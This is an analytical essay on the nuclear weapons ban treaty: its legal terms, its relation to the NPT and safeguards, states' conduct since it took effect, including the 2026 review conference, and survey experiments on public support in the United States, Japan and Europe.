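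The treaty also has no penalty for a government that cheats, although Article 5 obliges members to punish violations by people under their jurisdiction. Adding one would have raised the problem of the UN Security Council, where five nuclear-armed states have vetoes. It is hard to blame the negotiators entirely for the omission, because the nuclear-armed states had not published a design for verified and enforceable disarmament either. But a government that fears a rival will cheat would find little reassurance in the text.

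### If the Netherlands joined

The Netherlands hosts American nuclear bombs, and Dutch pilots train to deliver them in a war. If the Netherlands ratified the ban treaty, the treaty would bind it 90 days later. Within the next 30 days, it would have to declare that it hosted another state's nuclear weapons. NATO governments do not normally confirm where these bombs are, so even the declaration would break with alliance practice.

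The bombs would then have to leave within the 90-day limit. If that limit runs from the day the treaty takes effect for the Netherlands, the process would take about six months from ratification. The Dutch could not remove the bombs alone, because the United States owns and guards them. Once the bombs had gone, the Dutch government would send the UN a declaration confirming their removal. The authority would not have to check the removal, since its verification mandate in Article 4 covers possessors and former possessors but not hosts.

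Dutch pilots would also have to stop training for nuclear missions. The Netherlands could remain in NATO, whose founding treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, but its seat in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group would be hard to justify. It could argue that it attended only to oppose nuclear use, but other members of the ban treaty might reply that taking part in the planning counted as prohibited assistance. Under Article 12, it would also have to encourage the United States, its main protector, to join the ban treaty.

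None of this would bind the United States, which could take the bombs home or move them to another ally, so the number of warheads in the world might not fall. The departure would still be strong evidence for the stigma theory, because a government would have given up something that it and its allies valued.

### Victims, persuasion and withdrawal

Articles 6 and 7 deal with harm that nuclear weapons have already caused. Each member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction who have suffered from the use or testing of these weapons. It must also take steps to clean up contaminated land. BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026) counts these duties among the treaty's most ambitious and complex commitments.

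The main responsibility falls on the country where the victims live, even if another country exploded the bombs. Kazakhstan has to help people harmed by Soviet tests, and Kiribati those harmed by British and American ones. Article 7 makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting the affected members, but no such state has joined. Other members must contribute if they are "in a position to do so", which lets each government judge its own capacity. The members have agreed on an international mechanism for helping victims but deferred a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

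Article 12 obliges every member to encourage other states to join. The 2022 action plan interprets this duty broadly. Members are to visit capitals, raise the treaty at other international meetings, and promote its arguments even where a signature is unlikely. They are also to offer dialogue to states committed to deterrence and answer their criticisms with facts. Article 8 requires members to invite non-members to their meetings as observers. These provisions suit a campaign to stigmatize nuclear weapons, which depends on continued argument with governments that would rather ignore it.

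A member can leave the ban treaty if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give twelve months' notice, compared with three under a similar clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it is a party to an armed conflict when the twelve months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. A sceptic would object that this keeps a country from leaving when it may most want nuclear weapons. The drafters could reply that a ban that lapsed in wartime would be worth little. In practice, a government that believed its survival was at stake might ignore the clause, and the other members could not stop it.

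### Whom the treaty binds

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. By 10 March 2026, 74 states had consented to the ban treaty by ratifying or acceding, and 95 had signed it. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified has a weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. All other states are legally free to do what the treaty forbids, unless another rule prohibits it.

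The treaty binds only its members, though they sometimes write as if it bound every state. Their 2022 declaration describes nuclear weapons as "explicitly and comprehensively prohibited by international law", which is true for them but not for non-members such as the United States and Japan. Norwegian People's Aid is more careful in its survey of 197 states. It rates members and signatories as "compliant" or "non-compliant" with the treaty, but rates the conduct of other states as "compatible" or "non-compatible" with it.

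The ban could still bind non-members through customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Diplomats had immunity by custom for centuries before governments wrote it into a treaty in 1961. A treaty rule can also become custom later, if states outside the treaty begin to treat it as binding on everyone.

A nuclear ban would find it very difficult to become customary law. Lawyers look for a practice that is widespread and that includes the states most affected by the rule. More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons, but this proves little, because nearly all of them had already promised in the NPT not to acquire any. The possessors keep their weapons for deterrence, and the umbrella states rely on that deterrence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that it could not ignore the policy of deterrence, to which "an appreciable section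 of the international community" had long adhered. Non-possessors can reply that they are among the most affected states too, since they would suffer fallout and famine from a nuclear war. That may strengthen their claim to a say, but the practice of the possessors and umbrella states would still contradict the rule.

A treaty's rules can become customary law, which can bind even states that never signed the treaty. Nuclear-armed states therefore keep denying that the ban applies to them. A customary rule does not bind a state that openly objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting since. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. Because others may take silence for acceptance, the five nuclear-weapon states declared together in October 2018 that the treaty would not bind them and that they did "not accept any claim" that it contributed to customary law. Their objection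 also makes it harder for a general rule to form. But objecting is an easy legal precaution, and it does not show that they expect such a rule.

A peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of genocide, is so fundamental that states cannot exempt themselves from it even by objecting persistently. In their 2022 declaration, the treaty's members referred to "steadily building a robust global peremptory norm" against nuclear weapons. Such a norm would bind the nuclear-armed states despite their objections, but it needs acceptance by the international community as a whole. That is unlikely to happen soon, because nine nuclear-armed states and more than thirty umbrella states are opposed.

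### Does the ban undermine the NPT?

In the same 2018 statement, the five nuclear-weapon states said that the ban treaty "contradicts, and risks undermining" the NPT. Their best legal argument rests on Article 18 of the ban treaty, which protects members' obligations under existing agreements only where those obligations are "consistent with the Treaty". This seems to rank the new treaty above the old one. The NPT also recognises five nuclear-weapon states and sets them no deadline for disarming, while the ban treaty treats possession as wrong for everyone. On a narrow reading of Article VI, which Perkovich describes, the NPT requires only an honest attempt to negotiate, in the context of general disarmament. Its rules against the spread of nuclear weapons are much more precise, which suggests that non-proliferation is its central purpose. The United States took this view in its closing statement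 at the 2026 review conference, quoted by InDepthNews: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

Supporters answer that two treaties contradict each other only if a state cannot obey both. The NPT does not oblige any state to have nuclear weapons, host them or approve of them, so a member of both treaties can keep all its promises. The NPT defines which states count as nuclear-weapon states, but this definition does not give them a permanent right to their arsenals. Article VI also applies to every party, so non-possessors can claim that they were carrying out their own duty to pursue "effective measures". Austria made this case on behalf of ten governments in 2019, calling the two treaties "fully compatible".

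They can also point to later promises by the nuclear-weapon states. To get the NPT extended in 1995, those states reaffirmed Article VI and agreed to "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal. The parties agreed on thirteen steps in 2000 and on twenty-two disarmament actions in 2010. By 2015, there had been clear progress on five of the twenty-two actions and limited progress on six others, according to a Reaching Critical Will assessment that Perkovich cites. Perkovich, though critical of the ban, concludes that these commitments settled the meaning of Article VI politically, even if lawyers continue to argue about it.

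The supporters are right that the ban does not contradict the NPT. It is harder to say whether the ban is an "effective measure" under Article VI, because that depends on what it achieves rather than on the article's wording. Whether it undermines the NPT likewise depends on how states behave. One small piece of evidence comes from the 2026 review conference, where negotiators weakened much of the disarmament section but kept a reference to the ban treaty in their fourth revised draft, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. At least some opponents of the ban must have found the reference tolerable, although the conference did not adopt the draft.

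### Safeguards, nuclear energy and the price of a broad coalition

The five also complained that the ban treaty "fails to meet the highest standards of non-proliferation". They meant its safeguards, the inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the standard comprehensive agreement, inspectors concentrate on the material and sites a state has declared. Iraq exposed the weakness of this approach by running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. In 1997 the agency therefore approved the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept and which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites.

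Article 3 requires non-possessors to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement but not the Additional Protocol. The critics' best argument is that the drafters knew Iraq had hidden a weapons program under the older standard and chose that standard anyway. Good inspections would matter more as arsenals shrank, because ten hidden bombs, which make little difference among 12,000 warheads, could make their owner dominant if no one else had any.

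Austria replied in 2019 that Article 3 sets a minimum. A state that already had stronger safeguards when the treaty took effect must keep them, which the NPT does not require, but a state that accepts the Additional Protocol later seems free to drop it. The rules are stricter for former possessors, whose inspection agreements must give credible assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material or activities. So the ban treaty does not lower the NPT's standard, but its negotiators missed an opportunity to raise it for everyone else.

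Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted to make the Additional Protocol the inspection standard, and several other governments refused. Brazil, Argentina, Algeria, Egypt and Venezuela had long rejected it on principle, arguing that rich countries kept adding inspections while the countries with nuclear weapons failed to disarm. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, supported these five, including some that had accepted the protocol themselves. At the opening of the negotiations, South Africa's ambassador asked that the ban impose no obligations beyond those of the NPT and no restrictions on peaceful nuclear energy. Tanzania's ambassador called peaceful nuclear technology the best innovation of the century.

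The first draft had no wording to protect nuclear energy, and Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba and the Philippines then asked for some. In wording almost identical to Cuba's proposal, the final preamble leaves untouched members' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. No government openly opposed this, though an international physicians' group had warned that the treaty should not encourage nuclear power. Some campaigners found it odd that a treaty inspired by the harm from radiation should protect an industry that can also cause that harm.

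Protecting the right to nuclear energy was probably a condition of wide support from the Global South, the developing countries that supplied most of the votes. Without that protection, or with compulsory extra inspections, many of them might have seen the ban as another way to keep advanced technology from them, and the treaty might have struggled to get the fifty ratifications it needed to enter into force. The speeches do not prove this, because a government can ask for a clause without being ready to reject the treaty over it. But several governments praised the right again at the 2022 meeting, after they had secured it, so it was more than a bargaining position.

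The coalition was broad partly because the treaty required so little of its members' own nuclear industries. Members agreed fairly easily to ban weapons they did not have, but some would not accept closer inspection of nuclear technology they had or hoped to acquire. To keep their support, negotiators settled for a weaker safeguards standard, which gave the nuclear-weapon states one of their better arguments against the treaty.

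## What states have done since the treaty took force

By the end of 2020, 51 states had ratified the ban treaty, one more than it needed to take effect the following January. According to the UN News report *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (allAfrica, 2026), the treaty had 75 parties when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. None of these 101 states has nuclear weapons or relies on an ally's for protection.

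### Slow growth after the first third

| End of year | Parties | Parties and signatories together |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51 | 88 |
| 2021 | 59 | 89 |
| 2022 | 68 | 94 |
| 2023 | 69 | 97 |
| 2024 | 73 | 98 |
| 2025 | 74 | 99 |
| 2026 (November) | 75 | 101 |

The Federation of American Scientists' *TPNW 3MSP overview and reflections* reported in March 2025 that the treaty was one country short of a global majority. The treaty has since passed that mark. Supporters treat this as a milestone, though it has no legal effect.

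The pace of ratification counts against the stigma account, which expects adoption to speed up after the tipping point. The treaty passed that point, 66 parties, in 2022, when nine states joined, but only seven have joined in the four years since. Plenty of likely candidates remained, since fewer than half of the 155 states whose defence involves no nuclear weapons are parties. Ratification takes parliamentary time and brings few practical benefits to a government without nuclear weapons, so many of these states may have given priority to more urgent matters. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, an analysis on a personal website, reports that Djibouti, Mozambique and Madagascar signalled that they would join soon. If all three do, they will outnumber the states that joined in 2025 and 2026 combined.

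The United States had tried to stop the treaty before it took effect. In October 2020, as ratifications approached fifty, it sent governments that had joined a letter, obtained by the Associated Press, saying they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw. Jamaica, Nauru and Honduras ratified within days of the letter's publication, bringing the total to fifty, and no party has withdrawn since. The letter may have had more influence on undecided governments, but a government that quietly drops a plan to ratify leaves no record. Like the American paper to NATO in 2016, the letter is evidence that Washington feared what the treaty might do, but not that the treaty could do it.

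### What the members did

The parties first met in Vienna in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Common Dreams' *Amid Putin's Saber-Rattling, 65 Nations Condemn Any and All Nuclear Threats* (2022) reports that they condemned every nuclear threat, explicit or implicit, whatever the circumstances. Their declaration did not name Russia. The members object to NATO's deterrence as well as to Moscow's threats, so they used general wording, though it could easily look evasive in Kyiv.

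At their second meeting, in New York in late 2023, the members took up the complaint that the ban ignored security. UNODA's *Treaty overview* records that they set up a consultative process on states' security concerns. The TPNW states parties (2023) declared that the continued existence of nuclear weapons undermined the security of all states. They went further at the third meeting, chaired by Kazakhstan in March 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW meeting of states parties sets out the next phase of work* quotes their objection that deterrence "is posited on the very existence of nuclear risk". In a statement to the UN that year, South Africa described nuclear weapons as a threat to every state, whether it has them, relies on them or opposes them.

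At the humanitarian conferences, states without nuclear weapons had claimed a say because they would suffer if deterrence failed. They now also argued that deterrence makes them less secure while it lasts, which challenges nuclear-armed states on the subject those states know best. Both arguments are incomplete because they leave open what would happen without the weapons.

South Africa presided over the review conference, which ran until 4 December 2026. Arete News reports that the members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. In the declaration, quoted in Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and called on all other states to join. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, a Japanese campaigner's newsletter, adds that they expressed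 alarm at talk that makes proliferation seem normal and at moves to deploy new types of nuclear weapons. The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo, said that the idea of keeping the weapons for ever without ever using them "defies credibility". He is right over an unlimited time, provided the yearly risk of use never falls close to zero. But defenders of deterrence can answer that they promise to keep it only until something safer replaces it.

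Nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), which reproduces ICAN's account, reports that more countries took part in the review than in any earlier meeting. Perera counts 46 observer states. Vienna had 34, but observers have included signatories that had not yet ratified, so their number is a poor measure of interest among governments that reject the treaty. Members also agreed on a plan for recruiting more states. According to Perera, they made their 15-member Scientific Advisory Group permanent and will next meet in late 2028, chaired by Indonesia.

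The treaty's members made less progress on money for victims. In 2023 they planned to work towards a trust fund by their third meeting, but that meeting did not set one up, and the review conference postponed it again. According to Perera, a committee will keep working on the fund, and the UN's disarmament office will run a database that matches states needing help with states offering it. Members did agree on an assistance mechanism, but it is voluntary. Several nuclear-armed states that have tested weapons have far larger budgets than Kazakhstan or Kiribati, but none of them has joined the treaty.

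### Warheads, money and threats

Kristensen and Korda's estimate of the world's warheads fell from about 13,080 in January 2021 to 12,187 in January 2026. This looks like disarmament, but most of the fall came from Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number in military stockpiles rose slightly, from about 9,620 to 9,745, and the number on missiles or with aircraft rose from 3,825 to 4,012. Their country estimates for the treaty's first four years show where the changes were:

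| Possessor | All warheads, January 2021 | All warheads, January 2025 | Deployed, January 2021 | Deployed, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,255 | 5,459 | 1,625 | 1,718 |
| United States | 5,550 | 5,177 | 1,800 | 1,770 |
| China | 350 | 600 | 0 | 24 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 | 120 |
| India | 156 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 165 | 170 | 0 | 0 |
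| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| North Korea | 40–50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

China accounts for most of the growth. Britain's total stayed level, but in March 2021, two months after the treaty took effect, its government raised the ceiling on the stockpile to 260 warheads and abandoned a plan to cut it to 180.

ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states increased their spending on nuclear weapons from $82.4 billion in 2021 to just over $100 billion in 2024. American consumer prices rose by about 16 per cent between those years, so inflation probably accounts for most of the increase.

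The two largest nuclear arsenals are also no longer legally limited. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later with no successor. According to allAfrica, Khalilur Rahman, president of the UN General Assembly, told the review conference that its expiry left strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

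More states have moved towards hosting or sharing nuclear weapons, which the ban treaty forbids. In 2022 Belarus dropped its constitutional aim of being free of nuclear weapons, and the next year Russia announced that it would station some there. South Korea and the United States agreed in 2023 to set up a joint group on nuclear planning. Britain, which already has nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that it would buy American aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs and join NATO's nuclear mission.

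Leaders have also made nuclear threats in wartime. Three days after invading Ukraine, President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. In September 2022 he promised to use all available means to defend what he called Russian territory, and added that he was not bluffing. In November 2024 Russia revised its published doctrine to allow nuclear use in more circumstances. The threats drew diplomatic opposition, but not enough to stop them. In March 2022, 141 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that condemned the alert along with the invasion, and in November 2022 China's president publicly opposed nuclear threats.

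On 19 November 2026, eleven days before the review conference, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the same statement in 1985. In an opinion article, *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review*, Asagiri (2026) reports that Xi Jinping also called for nuclear weapons to be "completely banned and thoroughly destroyed", and notes that Xi had used similar words in Geneva in 2017. That speech was in January, before negotiations on the ban treaty had begun, so his call in Shenzhen is weak evidence of the treaty's influence.

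The summit is also a discouraging result for the resistance account, because it did nothing to improve the standing of states without nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, three nuclear-armed states with well over four-fifths of the world's warheads discussed among themselves how to reduce nuclear risks. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference in New York, where states without nuclear weapons were discussing the same thing.

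### The umbrella states

Four NATO members, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, observed the Vienna meeting in 2022, as did Australia, Finland and Sweden. Finland and Sweden had just applied to join NATO. Observing does not commit a government to anything. But in 2017 the Netherlands had been the only NATO member to take part in the treaty negotiations, so campaigners could reasonably see the presence of four as the start of the wavering that the stigma account predicts.

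The four NATO countries that attended the first meeting later stopped coming. The Netherlands missed the second meeting in 2023, and all four missed the third in 2025. Norway's foreign minister was then again Espen Barth Eide, who had opened the first humanitarian conference in Oslo twelve years earlier. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the NATO countries as absent from the review conference too.

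The order of events suggests that the war was a major reason for this. In the autumn of 2021, before the invasion, new governments in Norway and Germany promised to attend as observers, and they kept that promise after it. Germany still told the Vienna meeting that it could not join the treaty, because membership would conflict with its place in NATO and with nuclear deterrence. After three years of war, the same countries had stopped attending. Finland went further than any of them by moving under NATO's nuclear umbrella in 2023, and Sweden did the same in 2024, although it had voted for the ban treaty in 2017.

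Australia is the closest thing to a success for the campaign. The Labor Party, which took office in May 2022, had promised in opposition to sign the treaty. That October, Australia abstained on the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty, after voting against it for five years. The American embassy in Canberra publicly warned in response that the treaty would not allow the kind of protection the United States gives its allies. Australia has not signed, but it has kept sending observers. Democracy Now! reports that Australia was absent in 2026, but Kawasaki announced three days before the opening that the deputy speaker of Australia's lower house would observe. Kawasaki's report is probably right, because it is more specific and fits Australia's earlier practice.

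Japan has never observed a meeting of the treaty's parties, although Mabhongo especially wanted it to come because it is the only country to have suffered atomic bombings in war. Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi said on 24 November that the treaty was inconsistent with Japan's deterrence policy and that attending "would send the wrong message", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026). The mayor of Hiroshima replied that this was clearly contrary to the survivors' wishes. Motegi also said that Japan was trying to act as a bridge between states with and without nuclear weapons, and that attending could lose it the support of nuclear-armed states for that work, according to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*.

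A state can hardly act as a bridge if one side's disapproval can stop it from visiting the other. The treaty's members also claim this role, crediting the majority of non-nuclear-armed states with "bridging divides" (Kuramitsu 2025, *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers*). Australia observed several of the treaty's meetings and its alliance with the United States survived, which suggests that Motegi overstated the danger. His argument about security is harder to dismiss, because Japan is much closer than Australia to China's and North Korea's missiles.

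Japan may also soon loosen its own restrictions. Since the 1960s its governments have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Asagiri reports that Sanae Takaichi's government is considering an explicit emergency exception to the third promise in its revised security documents. If it adopts the exception, Japan will have become more willing to allow nuclear weapons in, even though it has the strongest historical reason of any state to feel a stigma against them.

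So far, the umbrella states have behaved much as the sceptics predicted. Most of the visible movement since 2022 has been towards nuclear weapons, which counts against the stigma account. The sceptics' case would be stronger if only threats had changed, but Norway, Germany and Australia began observing the treaty's meetings soon after centre-left parties came to power. Domestic politics clearly matters too, and it could shift again.

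### The NPT without a text

In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The three conferences failed because of disputes over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran, not over the ban, and the first failure came two years before the ban treaty existed. The failures therefore give little support to the warning that the ban would undermine the NPT.

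The most serious damage to the NPT has come from war. The International Atomic Energy Agency lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, according to Arete News, and Iran says the war made inspections impossible. Iran voted for the ban treaty in 2017 but never signed it, so the ban is very unlikely to have caused this damage. No party to the ban has left the NPT.

A reference to the ban treaty survived into the fourth revised draft in 2026, but the ban's supporters were defending a concession already present in the 2022 draft, not improving on it. That earlier draft, which Russia alone blocked, recorded that states had adopted the treaty, that it had entered into force and that its parties had met. The three Western nuclear-weapon states were willing to accept that paragraph, a modest concession because it only acknowledged that the treaty exists.

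### If there had been no treaty

Suppose the negotiating conference of July 2017 had broken up without a text. Would today's arsenals look any different?

The treaty probably didn't cause the nuclear-armed states' buildups. China's arsenal was growing before the treaty took effect, from about 270 warheads in early 2017 to 350 four years later. The United States had decided years before the treaty to replace its nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new Russian nuclear weapons, which engineers must have been developing long before anyone drafted the ban. If rivalry and war would have enlarged the arsenals anyway, their growth doesn't prove that the treaty failed, only that any restraint it produced was too weak to offset those pressures.

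Someone could still argue that the build-up would have been faster without the treaty. A rough check is to compare the possessors where campaigners can lobby freely with those where they can't. From 2021 to 2025 the British and French arsenals stayed level and the American one shrank, while China's grew by about 70 per cent. This fits the harm account. But until 2021 Britain had planned to shrink its stockpile, and it raised its ceiling when the treaty was already in force. The American decline also came largely from dismantling old warheads. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for either supporters or opponents.

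The treaty's influence on Russia is no easier to find. Its members condemned nuclear threats in June 2022, but the General Assembly had already condemned Russia's nuclear alert in March, with many more states in support and without the treaty playing any part in the vote. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but it had several reasons to hold back besides the treaty, including American warnings, Chinese objections and the doubtful military value of nuclear strikes near its own troops. If the taboo against using nuclear weapons helped too, most of its strength must have come from the seventy years before the treaty.

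The observers are a slightly better test, because the allies all faced the same treaty but different threats. Norway, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands stopped attending during a war in Europe. Australia, far from that war, kept attending, and Japan, with two nuclear-armed rivals nearby, stayed away throughout. Threats therefore predict attendance fairly well, although half a dozen governments are a very small sample. Some other NATO members have withdrawn from the landmine treaty since the invasion, which suggests that the war turned governments against disarmament treaties in general.

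Without the treaty, however, those governments would have had nothing to observe. Because of it, ministers in Oslo, Berlin, Canberra and Tokyo have had to explain their position before each meeting. Motegi's press conference is a small example. But a government that explains itself and then carries on as before has answered its critics without yet giving them a share in the decision. Surveys and investment records are better evidence of whether such arguments have influenced voters or banks.

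The treaty's clearest addition is a duty to help people harmed by nuclear tests and to clean up the land. Neither the NPT nor any other global treaty contains such a duty. Perera includes among the findings on the review conference that France's National Assembly passed a reform of compensation for people harmed by French tests on 1 December 2026, the day after the conference opened. But France has had a compensation law since 2010, seven years before the ban treaty, and people in French Polynesia had long demanded a better one, so they might well have got the same reform without the conference in New York.

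### Choosing what to measure

Critics usually judge the treaty by what nuclear-armed states and their allies do, and by that measure its record is poor. Since 2021, the number of usable warheads has grown, and so has the number of states that rely on another country's nuclear weapons for protection. No binding agreement limits the two largest arsenals. Supporters answer that nobody expected nine governments to disarm in five years. They say the treaty should be judged by its effect on the standing of states without nuclear weapons, how governments talk about the weapons, and help for victims.

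In 2018, Ritchie and Egeland were already treating the nuclear-armed states' refusal to join as part of the treaty's purpose, so this standard wasn't simply adopted after the fact. But campaigners also hoped to make nuclear weapons embarrassing for America's allies, and it would be unfair to drop that test now that the allies have stopped attending the treaty's meetings.

The treaty's results are mixed by its supporters' own measures. Its members have criticized deterrence in steadily blunter terms, but these states had always rejected it, and their number grew only slowly. The change would be impressive if it came from states that used to defend deterrence. The language that nuclear-armed states used in Shenzhen predates the treaty.

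The members have gained some standing since 2016. They now have a regular forum where no possessor can veto the result, a permanent scientific group and a say over how any possessor that joined would disarm. APLN's *A United Voice Against Nuclear Weapons*, written after the 2025 meeting, stresses that half the world's countries now take part. In the stricter sense, though, standing requires recognition from the states that hold the weapons. None of those states has attended any of the four meetings, and the members still have no part in decisions about any warhead.

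Victim assistance may be the fairest of the three measures, because members can provide it without the consent of nuclear-armed states. It also tests whether members are willing to pay, unlike a declaration against deterrence. After five years in force, the treaty has a voluntary mechanism for helping victims but no trust fund to finance it.

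## Surveys of the public and records of investors

A treaty that governments reject might still influence them through voters, or through the banks and funds that finance weapons makers. Researchers have tested how firmly the public supports joining the ban treaty, and campaigners have spent more than a decade listing the investors in weapons makers.

### The same arguments in two countries

Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 Americans about joining the treaty. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read one of four messages opposing the treaty or, in a control group, no argument against it. Three of the messages used the American government's arguments, and the fourth described what other people thought. Because assignment was random, any difference between the groups too large to be sampling error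 must come from the messages.

Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, found no errors that changed its conclusions, and added separate results for men and women. The table gives the percentage-point change in support for joining.

| Message against joining | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| America needs the weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
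| The treaty has weak verification and enforcement | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| The treaty would subvert the norms of the NPT | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |
| People like the respondent oppose the treaty | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |

In the control group, roughly 65 per cent wanted to join the treaty (about 58 per cent of men and 72 per cent of women). Either of the two strongest messages was therefore enough to push that share below half. This supports Perkovich's warning that campaigners might get the public debate they want and then lose it.

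The overall estimates have a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the experiment can't show which of those two messages works better, and the NPT message might have almost no effect. Daarstad and her co-authors conclude that the NPT message made men more favourable to the treaty, but a rise of 2.9 points could easily be chance. The 20-point difference between men's and women's reactions to the security message is harder to attribute to chance.

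Democrats reacted most to the complaint about weak verification, and Republicans to the argument about security. Better drafting could fix the verification problem but not the security one. None of the messages much changed people's general opposition to nuclear arms. Respondents could turn against the treaty and still dislike the weapons, much as Japan's government endorsed the humanitarian statements but refused to join the treaty.

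The same three researchers had already run a parallel experiment in Japan, with a very different result. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports a survey of 1,333 people, conducted from 9 to 12 August 2019 and matched to the population by age, gender and prefecture. Of the 260 who read no counter-argument, 75 per cent wanted Japan to join the treaty, 17.7 per cent did not, and 7.3 per cent were undecided. The other groups read that the treaty might undermine the American nuclear umbrella, that it lacked effective verification, that it might damage the NPT, or that 74 per cent of people who had answered like them opposed it. The researchers had invented the 74 per cent figure and told respondents so afterwards. Support stayed between 72 and 75 per cent in every group.

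Baron and colleagues conclude that the Japanese government "cannot shift public opinion" against the treaty with such arguments, but their data support a narrower claim. With about 260 people in each group, an observed fall from 75 to 72 per cent is compatible with a true fall of up to about ten points. The experiment rules out effects as large as the 17 and 19 points found in the United States, but not effects of eight or ten points. Reading one paragraph is also a poor test of a government campaign that might last for months.

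Japan's experience of the atomic bombings, and of hearing from the survivors ever since, may explain the difference. The survey also began on the anniversary of the attack on Nagasaki, which may have raised support a little. Japanese respondents had probably met the arguments before, so a short message added little, while many Americans may have been reading about the treaty for the first time. In an earlier pair of experiments by Baron, Japanese respondents were harder to persuade than Americans about nuclear energy as well as nuclear weapons, so some of the difference may have little to do with this treaty.

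Neither experiment shows that the treaty changed anyone's mind about nuclear weapons. Baron and colleagues cite a newspaper poll taken in 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test and eleven years before the ban treaty, in which 80 per cent of Japanese respondents wanted to keep the country's three non-nuclear promises. Campaigners in Japan could draw on this existing aversion, so the high support for joining the treaty isn't evidence that it created a new stigma.

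### Europe before and after the invasion

Before the war in Ukraine, European polls also found majorities in favor of joining the treaty. In 2018, YouGov asked people in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which all host American nuclear bombs, whether their country should sign. Roughly two-thirds or more in each country said yes. ICAN commissioned the poll, and respondents did not have to weigh signing against any harm to their country's alliance with the United States.

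The invasion appears to have changed German opinion about hosting American nuclear weapons. In a June 2022 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 52 per cent of Germans wanted the weapons to stay in the country and 39 per cent wanted them gone. Earlier polls had usually found majorities for removing them. The pollsters and questions differed, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction matches the German government's move away from the treaty's meetings.

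Most Germans still did not want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. A Forsa poll found almost two-thirds opposed in March 2025, when many Europeans doubted that the United States would still defend them. The war seems to have made Germans value an ally's nuclear protection more, while they remained reluctant to own the weapons. The ban treaty rejects both ownership and an ally's nuclear protection, which makes it harder to win a frightened public's support for the treaty than for a promise not to build a bomb.

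### How a government can ignore three-quarters of its voters

In 2020, Baron and colleagues predicted that Japan's government would "not be able to hide from the Treaty". They suggested sending a delegation to the first meeting of the treaty's members as a concession to public opinion. Japan did not attend that meeting or any later one.

One reason is that polls count supporters without measuring how much they care. In the Japanese control group, 72 per cent of people who identified with the governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted to join, although their party refused to. Evidently the disagreement had not driven them away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75 per cent of voters favour joining and 18 per cent oppose it, and that 3 per cent of the supporters and 15 per cent of the opponents would change their vote over it. Joining would then gain the government about 2.3 per cent of the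 electorate and lose it 2.7 per cent, so a government that wanted only to be re-elected would do better to stay out.

Baron and colleagues take the small number of undecided respondents as a sign that the treaty may matter a lot to the Japanese public. But everyone in the survey had just read a paragraph explaining the treaty, which makes it easy to form an opinion. A better test would be to ask people, before mentioning nuclear weapons, which issues decide their vote.

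Politicians are also less supportive of joining the treaty than their voters. According to APLN's *Grappling with the TPNW*, 71 per cent of the Japanese public favoured joining in the summer of 2021, but only 28 per cent of members of parliament did. Members of parliament deal with American officials who oppose the treaty, and they would take the blame if the alliance suffered. The gap could mean that they ignore the public or that they know more about the risks of joining, and the poll cannot show which.

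Polls in most allied countries also measure opinion before any real public debate, and the American experiment suggests how much that opinion could change once the government joined the debate. An official warning about security would probably sway people even more during a crisis than in an online survey.

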